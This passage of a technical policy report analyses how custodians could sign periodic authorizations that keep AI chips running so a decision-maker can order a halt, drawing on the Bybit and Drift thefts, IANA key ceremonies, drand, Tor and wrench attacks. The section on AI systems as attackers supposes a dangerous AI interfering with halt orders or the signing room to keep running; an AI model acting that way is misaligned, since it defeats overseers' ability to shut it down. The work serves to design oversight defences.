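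To prevent an intruder from obtaining signatures for future weeks, the HSM would need a clock that the operators cannot change and a rule against signing for any week but the next. Requiring it to sign week numbers in order would not be enough, since the intruder can request them in order. Witnesses could also compare the HSM's log with the number of signatures they watched. If the custodian reserved a one-time hash-based key for each week, it would discover the intrusion at its next session, when the HSM would not sign with the key the intruder had already used.

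### Deception: the Bybit signers

Bybit, another exchange, lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025 from a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. At least three people had to sign each transaction, and three signed the one that led to the theft. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers got those signatures.

The signers prepared and collected their approvals on a website run by another company, Safe. The attackers added code to the site that left other customers alone. When a Bybit signer opened a routine transfer, the code did the following:

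1. It saved a copy of the genuine transaction.
2. It substituted one that would give the attackers control of the wallet.
3. It sent the substitute to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. It attached the resulting signature to the genuine transaction, so the next signer saw nothing unusual on the website.

The signers' devices received the substitute transaction in a hard-to-read form. One sign of the substitution was a field that had changed from 0 to 1, but Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction with a 1 in that field a month earlier. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an analyst who says the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device.

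The attackers broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* dates the malicious code to 19 February, almost 47 hours before it took effect. The attackers kept to the developer's normal working hours, and Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says that nobody detected them until the theft. Bybit could then see that its money was gone, but a wrongful chip authorization would give no such sign, because the chips would keep running.

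Better key storage would not have prevented the Bybit hack, because the keys never left storage. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only ordinary transfers and shows them in readable form, and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules before it is sent.

### Whether a fixed weekly message prevents deception

A weekly broadcast authorization could easily follow both suggestions. It might be a single line such as "AI chips may run in week 412", with no amounts, addresses or program code. A small device with its own screen could display the whole message and reject any other wording. The device would have to sit between the signing computer and the HSM, because a corrupted computer could otherwise show it one message and send the HSM another. It should also come from a different supplier and run different software. The trick used on Bybit would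 fail against officers with such a device.

Per-chip authorization doesn't have this advantage, because a person can't learn anything from reading a random nonce. The attacker would try to get a fraudulent request past the software and the customer register instead of past a person.

Even with a fixed message, an attacker could trick officers into signing for a later week. Something similar happened in April 2026 at Drift, a cryptocurrency platform where two of five council members could approve any action. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that transactions on the network Drift used normally expire after about 90 seconds, but an optional feature lets people sign one now for use at any later time. The attackers got two members to sign away control of the platform without realizing it. According to BlockSec, the attackers held the signatures until they were ready, then used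 them in two quick transactions.

If an attacker tricks an officer into signing for week 421 instead of week 412, this causes no visible problem either, as long as someone also produces the authorization for week 412. The attacker can keep the extra signature until after a halt and use it to run chips for another week. The checking device can prevent this if it has its own reliable clock, though officers who regularly sign several weeks ahead would be easier to fool.

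A trick is harder to stop if it keeps the officers from learning that the decision-maker has ordered a halt. An attacker who delays that order until after the signing session gains a week. The checking device cannot help, because the message the officers sign is correct.

The defence depends on what the custodian does when no instruction arrives. If it signs by default, an attacker only has to block the order to stop, but if it signs only when instructed, the attacker has to forge an instruction. The decision-maker could make forgery difficult by digitally signing a new instruction for each week, which the device would check before letting the message through. The decision-maker's key would then also become a target, but the custodian could replace that key after a theft because it is not built into any chip. However, a lost instruction would cause an unwanted halt.

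### Petrie's threats and countermeasures

Petrie lists three threats to the system outside the chips.

| Threat | Result | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft | the thief can make unlimited valid licences | a quorum of independent parties; HSMs and strong physical access controls; different keys for different batches of chips |
| Key deletion | the chips stop permanently | encrypted backups in several regions; certified HSMs; physical access controls |
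| Network disruption | the chips cannot get new licences | licences that last for days; satellite links; carrying storage devices by hand |

The list has no separate entries for misuse or deception. A quorum partly protects against both if its members use separate equipment and do not all depend on one website.

Separate batch keys do much to limit the damage from a theft only if there are many of them. With ten keys for a million chips, one stolen key would still let a thief authorize 100,000 chips. Using 100 keys would reduce that to 10,000, the smallest number whose unauthorized use Petrie aims to prevent. The custodian would also have to store the keys apart, because a thief who can copy one key from an HSM can probably copy the others in it.

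More keys also mean more chances to lose one. Suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of being permanently lost during the chips' working life. With one key, there is a 1% chance that all million chips stop for good. With 100 keys, there is a 63% chance that at least one batch of 10,000 does. The expected loss is 10,000 chips in both cases, but using 100 keys makes a total loss far less likely. If the main fear is a worldwide halt, that is worth the higher chance of a smaller loss.

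Carrying data by hand is a practical remedy for network disruption. At about 10 kilobytes per chip, the nonces from a data centre with 100,000 chips would fit on a one-gigabyte memory stick. But the allowance in Petrie's main design returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. An attacker who cut both the network and the electricity could therefore stop the chips until a courier had made the round trip, even if the chips' licences had days left.

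### Recovery when the key is fixed

Organizations normally recover from a stolen key by telling every computer that relies on it to stop trusting it. Microsoft could do this quickly because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. Even a planned replacement of the DNS root key takes much longer. The computers that rely on that key accept a new one only if the old one has signed it, and only after waiting at least 30 days, as Hackaday explains. IANA began distributing the latest key in January 2025, 21 months before it replaced the old one.

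Neither method works on an offline chip with a hardwired public key. The chip's owner may also want the stolen key to keep working, since using it could avert a halt, whereas a web user is protected when the browser blocks a stolen key. The owner could block a message cancelling the key as easily as a stop command.

A stolen key therefore has to stop working without any message reaching the chip. In a broadcast scheme, designers could give the chip a different public key for each year and have it select the key by week number. A thief who copied the 2030 key could not sign for 2031. If the chip also recorded the highest week number it had accepted, the stolen key could keep the chip running for at most 52 weeks. Ed25519 public keys for ten years take up only 320 bytes. But the custodian would have to generate all ten private keys before manufacture and keep the later ones in different vaults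 from the key in use.

A 3-of-3 rule also limits the damage from one stolen key, because either of the other two bodies can still enforce a halt.

Without such precautions, the only remedy left is to replace or seize the chips. Petrie cites Luke Emberson and David Owen's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip carried a new key, the chips that accept the stolen key would make up half of total computing power after 10 months and an eighth after 30. But those chips would be as powerful as before, so if there were enough of them to train a dangerous model on the day of the theft, there would still be enough 30 months later.

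### States and insiders

Petrie designs mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and more ambitiously against a state that possesses the chips. Either would probably find the custodian an easier target than the chips. One stolen key unlocks every chip that accepts it, whereas tampering with the hardware requires defeating thousands of security blocks on each chip.

States already have experience with this kind of theft. The FBI blames North Korea for both the Bybit and Binance thefts, although Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reports that President Trump publicly questioned the Binance attribution. The Board traces Storm-0558's interest in authentication keys to break-ins in 2009 and 2011. North Korea's hackers revealed themselves when they moved the money. A state that wanted to keep its own AI projects running through a halt would have good reason to leave a stolen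 key unused until the halt began.

Attackers often get in through an insider's computer without the insider's knowledge. Microsoft suspects that attackers entered its network through an engineer from a company it had just bought, whose device they already controlled when Microsoft gave him access. The Bybit attackers used a developer's laptop, and the Binance attackers may have used an engineer's. A disloyal employee would not need to break in, and one of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses was that an insider stole the key while the company was creating it. A custodian can reduce both risks by ensuring that the people who write its software never hold signing cards and that no single engineer can change what the officers see. Officers who sign because of threats or legal orders are a separate problem.

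### AI systems as attackers

If a decision-maker orders a halt because an AI system has become dangerous, the attacker could be that system. It would be running on the chips in question and would have up to a week to act before the last authorization expires.

AI systems have become much better at finding ways into computers. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search automatically for flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers. Hackaday reports that the search produced 948 working methods for turning limited access to a standard desktop version into full control, for about $1.2 million. OpenAI advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with any account on an unpatched machine can take full control of it. This advice matters for any per-chip custodian that relies on ordinary user permissions to separate its staff from its signing service.

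Attackers are also using such tools. *The CIA, FBI and Binance hacks, and KXCO's open-source post-quantum packages* (Heffernan, 2026) relays an FBI alert about ARTEX, an AI intrusion tool. Some intruders who used it went from first targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The article promotes a security vendor's products, so the original alert would be better evidence.

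In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of the model's cyber capability in general.

None of this shows that an AI system can extract a key from an offline HSM. The Linux methods work only for someone who can already run code on the machine. An AI system without physical access would need either tampered equipment or software to enter the signing room or a person to act on its behalf.

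Tampered software is a realistic route of attack because every signing room contains programs from outside. In late October, attackers published a malicious version of an Anthropic programming tool under its official name in another company's software store. Hackaday reports that up to 5,000 people installed it in about eleven hours. A custodian can reduce this risk by freezing its signing software months before use and having separate teams build it from source code and compare the results.

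An AI system could also interfere with the halt order instead of attacking the signing room. The order passes from the decision-maker to the officers through email, telephones and office computers, all of which are easier to attack than an HSM. If the custodian used AI to sort its messages or check its instructions, the AI handling the order might be the system the decision-maker wanted to stop. The officers should therefore be able to receive and confirm a halt order in person, without help from AI.

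## Signing on schedule

The custodian of an authorization key has to sign a new authorization with it before each old one expires, so the key can't be kept secret by sealing it in a vault permanently. Signing on time is therefore a separate skill from keeping the key secret, and the two often conflict, because every extra lock must work and every extra witness or officer must be present on the day of signing.

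IANA, which manages the DNS root key, has the longest public record of an institution trying to do both. The root key signs only a short list of other keys, one of which Verisign uses to sign the contents of the root zone day to day. The signatures on the list last 21 days. If IANA stopped making them, computers that check DNS signatures would start to reject every answer once the last one expired, so the root already works somewhat like a dead man's switch.

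### A root key ceremony, step by step

IANA makes the signatures a quarter at a time. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), written by a Verisign engineer, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describe the sequence:

1. **Request.** A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it wants signed for the coming quarter. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, and each slot needs its own signature. IANA confirms the file's digest with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a telephone call.
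2. **Entry.** Staff escort the outside officers into the building. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room, and the administrator who runs the ceremony needs an internal witness to enter either.
3. **Safes.** One safe holds the HSMs. The other holds the officers' smartcards in deposit boxes. Different people know the two combinations. Each box needs two keys, one from the administrator and one from the officer.
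4. **Activation.** Staff start a laptop from a read-only disc and connect it to an HSM. Three of the site's seven officers use their cards to activate the HSM.
5. **Checking.** The signing program validates the request and displays its dates, along with the file's digest as a string of 32 ordinary words. A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while everyone compares them with the screen.
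6. **Signing.** The administrator tells the program to proceed, and it saves the nine signatures to a USB stick.
7. **Return.** Staff deactivate the HSM. IANA sends the signatures to Verisign, usually the next day, and Verisign checks them and loads them for use in the coming quarter.

IANA broadcasts the ceremony live and publishes the audit material afterwards. On 19 February 2026, IANA's cryptographic key manager announced the audit material for the 11 February ceremony (Foley, 2026).

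A weekly chip authorization would need less checking, because officers can read one line of text more easily than they can check nine sets of keys. The access steps would stay the same.

The staffing rules allow for absences. Each site needs at least two administrators, two internal witnesses and two system administrators. These six people may serve both sites. Each site also needs four people who know safe combinations, two for each safe, and they may not serve the other site. If nobody holds two roles, the two sites need at least 14 staff. They also need 14 outside officers, seven per site, and seven outsiders who hold shares of the backup key. One ceremony needs at least an administrator, a witness, someone to open each safe and three officers.

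The outside officers are volunteers from the technical community, and under the procedure they have no contractual duty to attend. This keeps them independent of IANA, but it also makes IANA rely on their goodwill to meet its deadlines. That has worked with four ceremonies a year, where each officer is needed at only one or two.

### The 2026 ceremonies

IANA alternates its ceremonies between El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and Culpeper, near Washington. Its ceremony pages for February, April and August, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 63* for November, give the timetables. The times in their log file names show roughly when signing began.

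| Date in 2026 | Site | Scheduled length, without lunch | First signing run, after scheduled start | Days before the quarter began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | El Segundo | 5 hours | 2 h 6 min | 49 |
| 30 April | Culpeper | 4.5 hours | 1 h 44 min | 62 |
| 12 August | El Segundo | 4 hours | 2 h 1 min | 50 |
| 12 November | Culpeper | 4.5 hours | 1 h 25 min | 50 |

Most of the afternoon goes to getting people and equipment safely in and out, and the signing takes little time. In November, IANA started four signing runs within 15 minutes, and the last came 48 minutes after the HSM's log began.

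The last column matters most for punctuality. IANA's procedure sets a deadline of 33 days before each quarter, and the 2026 ceremonies beat it by 16 to 29 days. IANA also reserves the day after each ceremony in case something goes wrong. *KSK Ceremony 61* (Foley, 2025) announced the April date and its backup more than four months ahead.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records signatures for all 57 quarters from Q1 2013 through Q1 2027. The narrowest margin was in late 2023, when IANA held the ceremony on 30 November for the quarter starting on 1 January. That was one day past the deadline in the 2022 procedure, but still 32 days before the signatures were needed.

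A custodian that signs weekly could not have a margin like that without signing several weeks ahead. IANA's record is good evidence that an institution can run a careful ceremony every few months for years, but much weaker evidence that one can meet a deadline with only a day or two to spare.

### The key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, IANA began signing with the replacement root key, only the second such change since 2010. Beforehand, ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reported that more than 95% of the resolvers (computers that look up names for users) sending data had accepted the new key. It warned that a network would lose all name lookups if its resolver checked signatures but lacked the new key.

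On 15 October ICANN announced that the switch to the new root-zone key had finished as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large disruption in the first two days, but it did find an administrator whose older Ubuntu mail servers had stopped resolving signed domains, which left email undelivered, and an Asus router owner whose firmware contained only the old key.

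These failures happened even though IANA had signed correctly and on time. A chip custodian could have the same trouble if one chip model misread a valid authorization, for instance when the week number reached four digits. Unlike the owner of a faulty router, a chip's owner could not switch off signature checking, so the custodian would need to test future authorizations on every chip model before manufacture.

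IANA had also prepared for problems with the change. At the August ceremony it produced four alternative sets of signatures for the last quarter of 2026, so that it could choose between them later without calling the officers back. One set made the change, another kept the old key in use for longer, and two reversed the change. The procedure allows IANA to postpone or reverse a change until it revokes the old key. JPRS says the revocation is due on 11 January 2027.

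IANA kept to its ceremony schedule much better than to its schedule for replacing the key. It had meant to replace the key every three years but took eight, because of the pandemic and the change of HSM supplier. The delay was tolerable because the internet could keep running on the old key, but chips would stop if an authorization were missed.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

IANA had planned ceremony 40 for Wednesday 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance found that a lock had failed on one of the two safes, so they could not reach the material inside. A locksmith had to drill the safe open. The ceremony took place on Sunday 16 February, according to the IANA list, which does not give the reason for the delay.

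The four-day delay did not affect the internet, because the signatures were for a quarter that began on 1 April, 45 days later. If a chip custodian signed every Wednesday for the week beginning the following Monday, the same delay would have left it one day to spare. If it signed on Fridays, the chips would have stopped on Monday and stayed off until Tuesday.

The backup day would not have helped in either case, because it was at the same site and depended on the same safe. IANA has a second site in Virginia with its own HSMs, but seven different officers could activate those, and few of them could have reached Virginia by the next day. A weekly custodian would need both sites ready in the same week, which means two sets of officers on call.

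The safes now get regular maintenance. IANA serviced both Culpeper safes the day before the April 2026 ceremony and filmed the work. Finding a fault a day ahead leaves time to call a locksmith, but not enough to avoid a delay.

During the pandemic, the equipment worked but people could not travel. IANA held ceremony 41 on 23 April 2020 with a small staff on site. Several officers sent their deposit-box keys to IANA in sealed packages and watched online as staff opened the boxes and used the officers' cards. IANA signed for three quarters at once, from July 2020 to March 2021, and did the same in February 2021 for the rest of that year. Wessels and Arends write that normal ceremonies in person resumed only in 2022.

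Three ceremonies thus covered seven quarters, and the root never lacked a signature. IANA had to loosen two protections to do this. For an afternoon, its own staff held everything they needed to use the key, while the outside officers could only watch a video feed. IANA also produced some signatures almost a year before they were to be used. Both changes were reasonable for the DNS because nobody wanted the root to stop. If a custodian did the same in an emergency under a scheme built to make stopping possible, it would remove the outside officers' veto when the staff were hardest to monitor.

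Smaller irregularities are common. An officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years in the role with no exceptions to the script. An exception is a recorded departure from the planned steps and does not necessarily threaten the signing. A custodian that allowed none would miss deadlines, but allowing them freely would make it easier for a dishonest insider to hide wrongdoing, so the custodian has to decide beforehand who may approve one.

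### From four ceremonies a year to 52

If a custodian ran IANA's ceremony every week, the workload would grow like this:

| | IANA in 2026 | The same ceremony weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremonies | 4 | 52 |
| Scheduled hours in session | 18 | 234 |
| Officer attendances, at three per ceremony | 12 | 156 |
| Average trips per officer, with 14 officers | 0.9 | 11 |
| Days reserved, with one backup day each | 8 | 104 |

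The officer figures are minimums. *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (Filip, 2023) also gives three officers as the least that IANA needs per ceremony, and a prudent organizer would invite more. With five officers at each weekly session, each officer's average rises to almost 19 trips a year. If each trip took three days, an officer would spend 56 days a year on the sessions, which few people with another career could do unpaid.

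Recruiting more officers would reduce each officer's travel but weaken the key's protection. To limit each officer to two trips a year, with three officers at each session, the custodian would need 78 officers, or 39 per site. Seven officers at a site can form 35 different groups of three, while 39 can form 9,139. A thief or briber could therefore choose the three weakest people from a much longer list. Raising the quorum would restore some protection, but each officer would have to travel more often again.

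The custodian could instead hire officers who live near the site. Seven people within an hour's drive could easily manage a weekly session, and they could come back the next morning if a lock jammed. But they would probably all be under one country's law, and if the custodian paid their salaries, they would be less independent of it than IANA's volunteers are of IANA.

The key could instead be kept where the officers work. In Buterin's scheme, each of the three bodies signs at its own premises with its own staff, so nobody has to fly in for a routine session. This is the most practical way to hold 52 sessions a year. Independence then has to come from the differences between the bodies, since each body's staff share an employer.

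Weekly sessions would also help staff remember safe combinations and would reveal a failing card reader within days. But audits would have to speed up. IANA took eight days to publish the February 2026 material, so at that pace the next weekly session would take place before outsiders could examine the last one. Witnesses would also probably pay less attention to a weekly session than to a rare one, and people who have read out the same line for years may stop listening to it.

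### drand: automatic signatures on a round number

Some networks automate signing and sign far more often than weekly. Of these, the closest to a broadcast authorization is drand, a public source of random numbers run by a group of organizations called the League of Entropy. The League's founding members in 2019 included Cloudflare and the Swiss university EPFL.

Each organization runs one or more servers, called nodes, that hold shares of one private key. At the scheduled start of each round, every node makes its part of a threshold signature on the round number and sends it to the others. Once enough parts have arrived, anyone can combine them into the finished signature, and a digest of that signature serves as the random number. The original network runs a round every 30 seconds and signs the previous signature along with the round number. A newer one, quicknet, runs a round every three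 seconds and signs only the round number.

In recent years the League has run a little over 20 nodes, and more than half must sign. With 22 nodes, for example, the quorum is 12, so any 11 can stop the output by not signing. The League's signature method, BLS, suits this work better than FROST in one respect. Each node can produce its part of the signature without first exchanging commitments with a chosen group, so the others can continue if one node doesn't respond. But checking a BLS signature takes more complex arithmetic than checking an Ed25519 signature, which would make each security block larger. A large quantum computer could break both schemes.

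Quicknet does almost exactly what a broadcast custodian would do, with "round 5,000,000" in place of "week 412". Several independent bodies jointly sign a predictable number on a fixed timetable, and the same short signature works for everybody. The members also reshare the key when organizations join or leave, as the holders of a hardwired key would have to.

Like custodians of chip authorization keys, the League could sign too far ahead. Honest software waits for each round's scheduled time, but nothing in the mathematics prevents a quorum from signing a future round today. Some people already rely on the League not to do this, because they encrypt messages that only the signature for a chosen future round can open. A dishonest quorum could open every such message at once and leave no public trace.

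If too many nodes go offline, drand stops until enough return. The nodes then produce the missed rounds faster than usual until they catch up. This helps the Filecoin blockchain, which needs a drand value for each step and can fill in the gap afterwards. It would not help chips, because an authorization for a week that has already passed cannot restore the lost computing time.

In 2023, the League launched a network called fastnet with three-second rounds. Its signatures arrived on time, but the League then found that the software departed from the published standard in one step of the calculation. It started quicknet with a new key and a corrected method, and asked users to switch. If a foundry had built fastnet's key and format into chips, the custodian would have had to keep producing the non-standard signatures for as long as the chips worked.

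Two differences limit what drand can prove about chip authorization. Its stakes are much lower, since a late round delays some lotteries and a blockchain rather than most of the world's AI computing, and no government has a strong reason to attack it. More importantly, drand's software signs automatically when the next round is due. The League's members have never had to decide each week whether to continue, so drand's punctuality is not evidence of how well they would agree, or how they would behave if one of them wanted to stop.

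The nodes also have to keep their shares online to sign this quickly. A weekly version could keep the shares offline, but it would lose much of the automation that makes drand punctual.

### Tor: an hourly vote with a grace period

The Tor network, which hides its users' locations by passing traffic through volunteer-run computers called relays, combines scheduled signing with some human judgement. Its users need a trustworthy list of relays, so a small group of directory authorities, nine in recent years, votes on a new list every hour. Users' software accepts the list only if more than half of the authorities have signed it. With nine authorities, a list needs five signatures, so no new list can be issued if five authorities are absent.

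Software casts the votes, but the people who run the authorities can tell it to reject a relay they think is malicious. Each authority keeps its long-term key offline and uses it to certify a temporary key for the hourly signatures. In early 2010, when Tor had seven authorities, intruders broke into two of them. That was fewer than the four needed to sign a false list, and the project replaced the affected keys through a software update.

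A list is valid for three hours, although a new one should appear after one hour. The authorities can therefore miss two votes in a row before the current list expires. But the long validity also means that some users may keep using a relay for up to three hours after the authorities have removed it.

Much of the software accepts even older lists, up to a day after they expire. This allowance kept ordinary browsing mostly working in January 2021, when a flood of requests overloaded the authorities and they failed to produce valid lists for several hours. The newer kind of onion service, a site reachable only through Tor, went down because its code required an unexpired list. The developers then changed that code to accept an expired one.

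Tor could repair its grace period after the outage, but Petrie's security blocks are circuits, so their designers would have to decide before the first chip is made how long an authorization lasts. The overload also shows that when signers must exchange messages on a fixed timetable, an attacker who knows it can concentrate on those few minutes. A custodian that signs offline and publishes one short message through many channels would be much harder to block this way.

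### How a buffer delays a halt

Tor's three hours illustrate, on a small scale, the main trade-off in scheduled signing. Releasing authorizations for the next *m* weeks protects chips from a missed signing, but an owner can also store the authorizations and run chips for up to *m* weeks after the decision-maker orders a halt.

If the custodian holds a session every week and tops up the released authorizations to *m* weeks each time, it can miss *m* − 1 sessions in a row before anything stops. The last column below compares the wait with Fithian's estimate of four to six months for training GPT-6 Astra.

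| Weeks released | Sessions it can miss in a row | Longest wait for a halt | Share of a four-to-six-month training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 week | 4–6% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 weeks | 15–23% |
| 13 | 12 | 13 weeks | 50–75% |

If the custodian releases one week of authorization at a time, every signing session has to succeed, and at the last minute. The custodian can leave time for problems by holding the session a few days before the current authorization expires, but if it publishes the new authorization immediately, each extra day adds a day to the longest time chips can keep running after a halt order. Holding the session on Wednesday for the week beginning on Monday leaves five days to deal with a jammed safe, but allows chips to run for up to 12 days after a halt order.

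Four weeks would cover nearly any equipment fault that a spare HSM or a locksmith can fix, and probably a dispute over who may enter a building. It might not cover a disruption as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. IANA held its adapted ceremony 43 days after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic on 11 March 2020. But IANA had no reason to hurry, and a custodian that had already written and rehearsed an emergency procedure could move faster.

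Thirteen weeks would have covered that gap comfortably. But a developer could complete half or more of a large training run before the halt took effect, which would defeat much of the purpose of a pause. Even one week would be a very long delay if an AI system were already acting dangerously.

Copying IANA's timetable would delay a halt for longer than the table indicates, because IANA signs well before the quarter starts. If a custodian had published authorizations valid until the end of March 2027 at a ceremony on 12 November 2026, chips could have kept running for 20 weeks after a halt order the next day. Publishing everything signed in April 2020 would have made a halt impossible for 49 weeks.

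A long buffer has little downside for the DNS because nobody plans to switch the root off, so IANA can choose its margin for reliability alone. A chip custodian must weigh the risk of halting chips too slowly in an emergency against the risk of halting them by accident. Anyone who wants the scheme mainly as an emergency brake should accept a short buffer and spend heavily on making each session succeed. Someone who thinks an emergency is unlikely and an accidental worldwide halt would be very damaging will want a longer buffer.

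Several bodies can keep different buffers, and the effect depends on how many of them must sign. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chips stop when the first body's authorizations run out. If one body releases only a week at a time, the chips can therefore be halted within a week, however far ahead the other two have released, but they also stop if that body misses a week. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chips run until the second-longest supply runs out, so halting them within a week requires two of the bodies to release a week at a time.

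### Signing early and releasing weekly

The custodian can partly avoid this trade-off by signing authorizations in advance and keeping them unpublished until they are due. It could hold four ceremonies a year, sign 13 weekly authorizations at each, and release one a week. Travel would then drop back to IANA's level, and a missed ceremony would do no harm until the stock ran out. A halt would still take effect within about a week, because the custodian would stop releasing authorizations.

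IANA already has rules for a similar situation. If it makes signatures for later periods during disaster recovery, it must withhold them from Verisign until they are due. It keeps copies in the secure facility and at another location. Paper copies go into tamper-evident bags that only authorized staff can reach, and digital copies must be encrypted.

Those rules protect the stored signatures much less strictly than the key. Using the key takes three outside officers, while staff alone can reach the stored signatures. This is acceptable for the DNS because a stolen signature has little use by itself. It authenticates a list of keys that Verisign controls, so a thief would also need one of Verisign's private keys to forge anything. A stolen chip authorization is usable by itself, so anyone who has the message for week 420 can run chips that week.

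The stored authorizations therefore need the same protection as the key until they are used. Stealing them does less damage, because someone who copies 12 future authorizations can keep the chips running for 12 weeks, whereas someone who copies the key can sign until the chips wear out. But those weeks would include the first weeks of a halt, when the decision-maker most needs the chips to be off. Copying an authorization also leaves no more trace than copying the key, and it is easier. An HSM can sign without revealing its key, but the custodian has to take an authorization out of storage in readable form to release it.

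Guarding the signed authorizations could bring back much of the work that signing early was supposed to save. If three officers must open a safe each week to remove one envelope, the custodian still holds 52 sessions a year. If a single clerk can open it, that clerk controls the chips for the rest of the quarter. The officers who signed 13 weeks of authorizations at once have then given up their weekly veto, much as a president gives up control over a launch by delegating the authority in advance.

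Secret sharing is a cheaper way to release them. At the ceremony, staff could encrypt each week's authorization under a different random key and divide that key among the officers so that, for example, any four of seven shares would rebuild it. Each week, officers who agreed to continue would send in their shares for that week remotely. Four shares would unlock that week's authorization and reveal nothing about the next. Section 3's objection to rebuilding a key on one machine hardly matters here, since the rebuilt key opens only a message that the custodian is about to publish.

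The officers would then keep their veto without travelling, but each would have to protect 13 small secrets at home or in an office. If four officers were burgled or careless, the quarter's remaining authorizations could be exposed. The machine that encrypts the authorizations would also hold all 13 of them unencrypted for a few minutes, so the ceremony would need the same precautions against hidden copies as creating a key.

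Releasing an authorization also has a deadline, but it is much easier to meet than a ceremony's because sending a share takes minutes rather than days, and an officer with a broken laptop can borrow another. Four people must still act every week. The custodian could remove that requirement by locking each authorization to a future drand round, so that it opens automatically on the right date. But then nobody could withhold an authorization, and a halt would have to wait until the whole stock had opened.

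Shorter periods become practical once releasing is this easy. A custodian could sign 91 daily authorizations each quarter and release one every day, which would shorten the longest wait for a halt to about a day. The officers would have seven times as many deadlines, and one evening's network failure could stop the chips unless the custodian released two or three days' authorizations at a time.

After a halt order, the custodian would want to destroy whatever remained in the store. Officers could make it unreadable by deleting enough of their shares, provided nobody had kept a copy. If the chips have a reliable clock, an undiscovered copy becomes useless after the last stored week. If the chips only have a counter that goes up, an owner could use the copy years later on any chip that had not yet accepted a higher number.

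## Coercion of staff and of the institution

*Coercion* means using threats or force to make a genuine key holder sign or refuse to sign. Unlike a victim of theft or deception, a coerced holder acts knowingly. A bribed holder does too, but wants to keep the bargain secret, whereas a coerced holder would call for help if it were safe. Alarms for officers can therefore help against coercion but not bribery.

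Lawful instruction can be hard to tell apart from coercion. A court order can be valid in the country where a custodian has its offices and still contradict the treaty that set up the scheme. A sensible test is whether the order comes from the decision-maker through the agreed procedure. If it doesn't, and a state backs it with fines, arrests or soldiers, the custodian is being coerced, even if local law permits both the order and its enforcement.

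| | Against individual officers | Against the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Demand to sign | kidnapping officers or threatening their relatives until they sign | a court order to sign; soldiers in the signing room |
| Demand to refuse | detaining or frightening off enough officers to prevent a session | an order forbidding the signature; police blocking the entrance |

A quorum protects unevenly against these demands. Forcing a signature takes k holders, while forcing a halt takes only a blocking set. Suppose that each of three bodies needs four of its seven officers to sign:

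| Rule among the three bodies | Officers needed to force a signature | Officers needed to force a halt | Institutions needed to force a signature | Institutions needed to force a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Forcing a halt is also easier than forcing a signature because it needs no secrecy. An attacker who wants a signature has to keep every coerced officer quiet until the signing session is over. If the officers raise the alarm and the custodian suspends signing while the police investigate, an attacker who wants a halt has succeeded.

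### Violence against cryptocurrency holders

The best evidence on physical coercion of key holders comes from cryptocurrency, where it is called a *wrench attack*, after a cartoon in which someone uses a five-dollar wrench to get past strong encryption. Olejnik, in *Physical attacks on crypto holders*, points out that the attacker can force the owner to send the money without breaking into the system. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) adds that the resulting transactions are technically valid and cannot be reversed.

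CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counts 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, up from 41 in 2024. Kidnapping was the most common method, with 25 cases. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) counts 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the first half of 2025. Between those periods, home invasions rose from one to 20 and kidnappings from 12 to 16.

Attackers pose as delivery workers, arrange fake business meetings, or intercept people between home and work. In January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and his wife from their home in France. They cut off one of his fingers and sent his business associates a video of it with a demand for €10 million. In the United Arab Emirates that October, attackers tortured Roman and Anna Novak for the keys to wallets supposedly holding $500 million, and killed them when the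 wallets turned out to hold much less.

The counts depend heavily on who is counting, as the figures for France in 2026 show:

| Source of the count | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, publicly known violent incidents | to mid-2026 | 30 |
| CertiK, public and verified | January to June | 33 |
| interior minister | January to June | 77 |
| Interior Ministry, including threats and extortion | January to mid-August | 90 |

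The first and last figures come from Comben (2026), *France Is World's Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners*, and the other two from CertiK. Many victims never go to the police, and the police may record an attack as an ordinary robbery. French cases get a lot of press coverage, which makes them easier to verify than attacks elsewhere. CertiK sells security services to executives, so it benefits if the danger looks large, although its French count is less than half the minister's.

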